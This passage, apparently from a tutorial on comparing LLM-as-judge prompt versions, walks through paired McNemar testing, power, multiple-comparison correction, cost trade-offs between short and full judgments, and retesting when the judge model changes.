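| Reasoning-first | Reason, score | Reverses the order |
| Evidence-first | Evidence, reason, score | Asks for quotes |

Everything else stays the same, including the rubric, model, temperature and numbered sentences. Evidence-first replies are longer, so a gain in the last row could come from the extra writing. A fifth version that asks for a longer reason without quotes would help separate the effect of quoting from the effect of length.

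Each version of the prompt needs its own pass mark because changing the order can shift the whole scale, as it did for most of Chen and colleagues' judges. The pass mark should be chosen on the development set and then fixed.

For pairwise judging, each version should run in both answer orders, with the two verdicts counted as one item. Each version should also run several times to measure noise. A few samples in Google's demonstration gave inconsistent results, although Google states that temperature 0 makes a judge completely consistent. Five runs on 300 summaries still test only 300 items, so the developer should average the runs for each summary before comparing versions.

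### Is a five-point gain real?

Suppose the old prompt is right on 210 of 300 held-out summaries and the new one on 225. Because both prompts judged the same summaries, we can sort the results into four groups:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 195 | 15 |
| Old prompt wrong | 30 | 60 |

The 195 summaries that both got right and the 60 that both got wrong don't favour either prompt. Let $b = 30$ be the number that only the new prompt got right, $c = 15$ the number that only the old one got right, and $n = 300$. The gain and its standard error are

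$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.022$$

The 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, or about 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether the disagreements between the prompts are more lopsided than coin tosses would be:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{15^2}{45} = 5.0$$

This is above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level, and gives a p-value of about 0.025. An exact binomial test gives 0.036. The new prompt is probably better, but the gain could be anything from trivial to large.

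Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of summaries. The interval would then run from about −2 to 12 points, so the gain could be noise. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the prompts disagree. If the new prompt alone had been right on 60 summaries and the old one alone on 45, the gain would still be 5 points, but McNemar's statistic would be only 2.1. Published comparisons should therefore report how many summaries each prompt alone got right.

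Even 300 summaries is a small sample for detecting a 5-point gain. If that is the true gain and the prompts give different results on 15% of summaries, the difference will be statistically significant in only about 60% of tests of this size. Raising that to 80% would take about 470 summaries.

The four versions in the table give three comparisons between neighbouring rows, and so three chances of a false alarm. The Holm correction compares the smallest of the three probabilities with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first probability above its threshold. If the five-point gain's probability of 0.025 is the smallest, the gain is no longer significant. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik applied this correction to strategies for reducing judges' biases, and a 4.7-point gain with an uncorrected probability of 0.004 was no longer significant.

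McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded examples to their chemistry judge's prompt, 54 decisions improved and 32 got worse. The formula would give 5.6, which looks like a significant gain. They didn't use it, because each student's answer accounts for six to eight of the 819 decisions, and a judge that misunderstands an answer may get several of them wrong. The same problem arises if the clinic test includes many summaries of one notice. A bootstrap that resamples whole notices, with all their summaries, gives a more accurate interval.

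### One long judgment or several short ones

An evidence-first reply may beat a bare score only because it costs more, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. Suppose an API charges one unit for each token read and five for each token written. With a 400-token prompt, a full judgment of 200 tokens costs 400 + 5 × 200 = 1,400 units, and a bare score of 5 tokens costs 400 + 5 × 5 = 425. The developer can buy three bare scores for less than the price of one full judgment.

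If a longer source brings the whole prompt to 5,000 tokens, the full judgment costs 6,000 and the bare score 5,025, so two bare scores cost more than one full judgment unless the API discounts repeated prompts. Short judgments are therefore a serious alternative for short texts, but much less so for long ones. For a reasoning model, the cost includes hidden tokens, which can make even a one-digit reply expensive.

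The developer must sample the three bare scores at a temperature above 0 and set a separate pass mark for their average, which can fall between whole numbers. The developer then compares the average with the single full judgment on the same 300 summaries, using the same paired test.

Another way to use the budget is to get one score from each of several models. Apollo Research found that combining judges this way worked better than resampling. This makes sense if the models make different mistakes. If the short judgments perform better, you can use them for the score, and the full prompt is still useful when someone needs to see the evidence.

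### Testing again when the model changes

A result from this procedure applies only to the prompt and model tested. In Soumik's comparison, the same strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for a Llama model. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant, so a team that had tested only Claude would have expected far too large a gain for GPT-4o.

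Changing the judge can also change the conclusion about the systems it judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Rao and Callison-Burch found a significant difference between the two best AI research tools in their test (p = 0.003). Gemini 3 Flash ranked the tools in the same order, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.219).

Google advises realigning the judge whenever the underlying model changes. That means choosing new pass marks on the development set and running both the old and the new prompt on the new model. If the developer instead compared the new prompt's score with the old prompt's score from the previous model, the effects of the two changes would be mixed together. The developer should also request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, so that the model can't change unnoticed. The held-out set needs freshly labelled summaries too, because a set that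 has already been used to choose between prompts several times is no longer a fair test. If the new model reasons before it replies, the developer should retest the "reason" field first.
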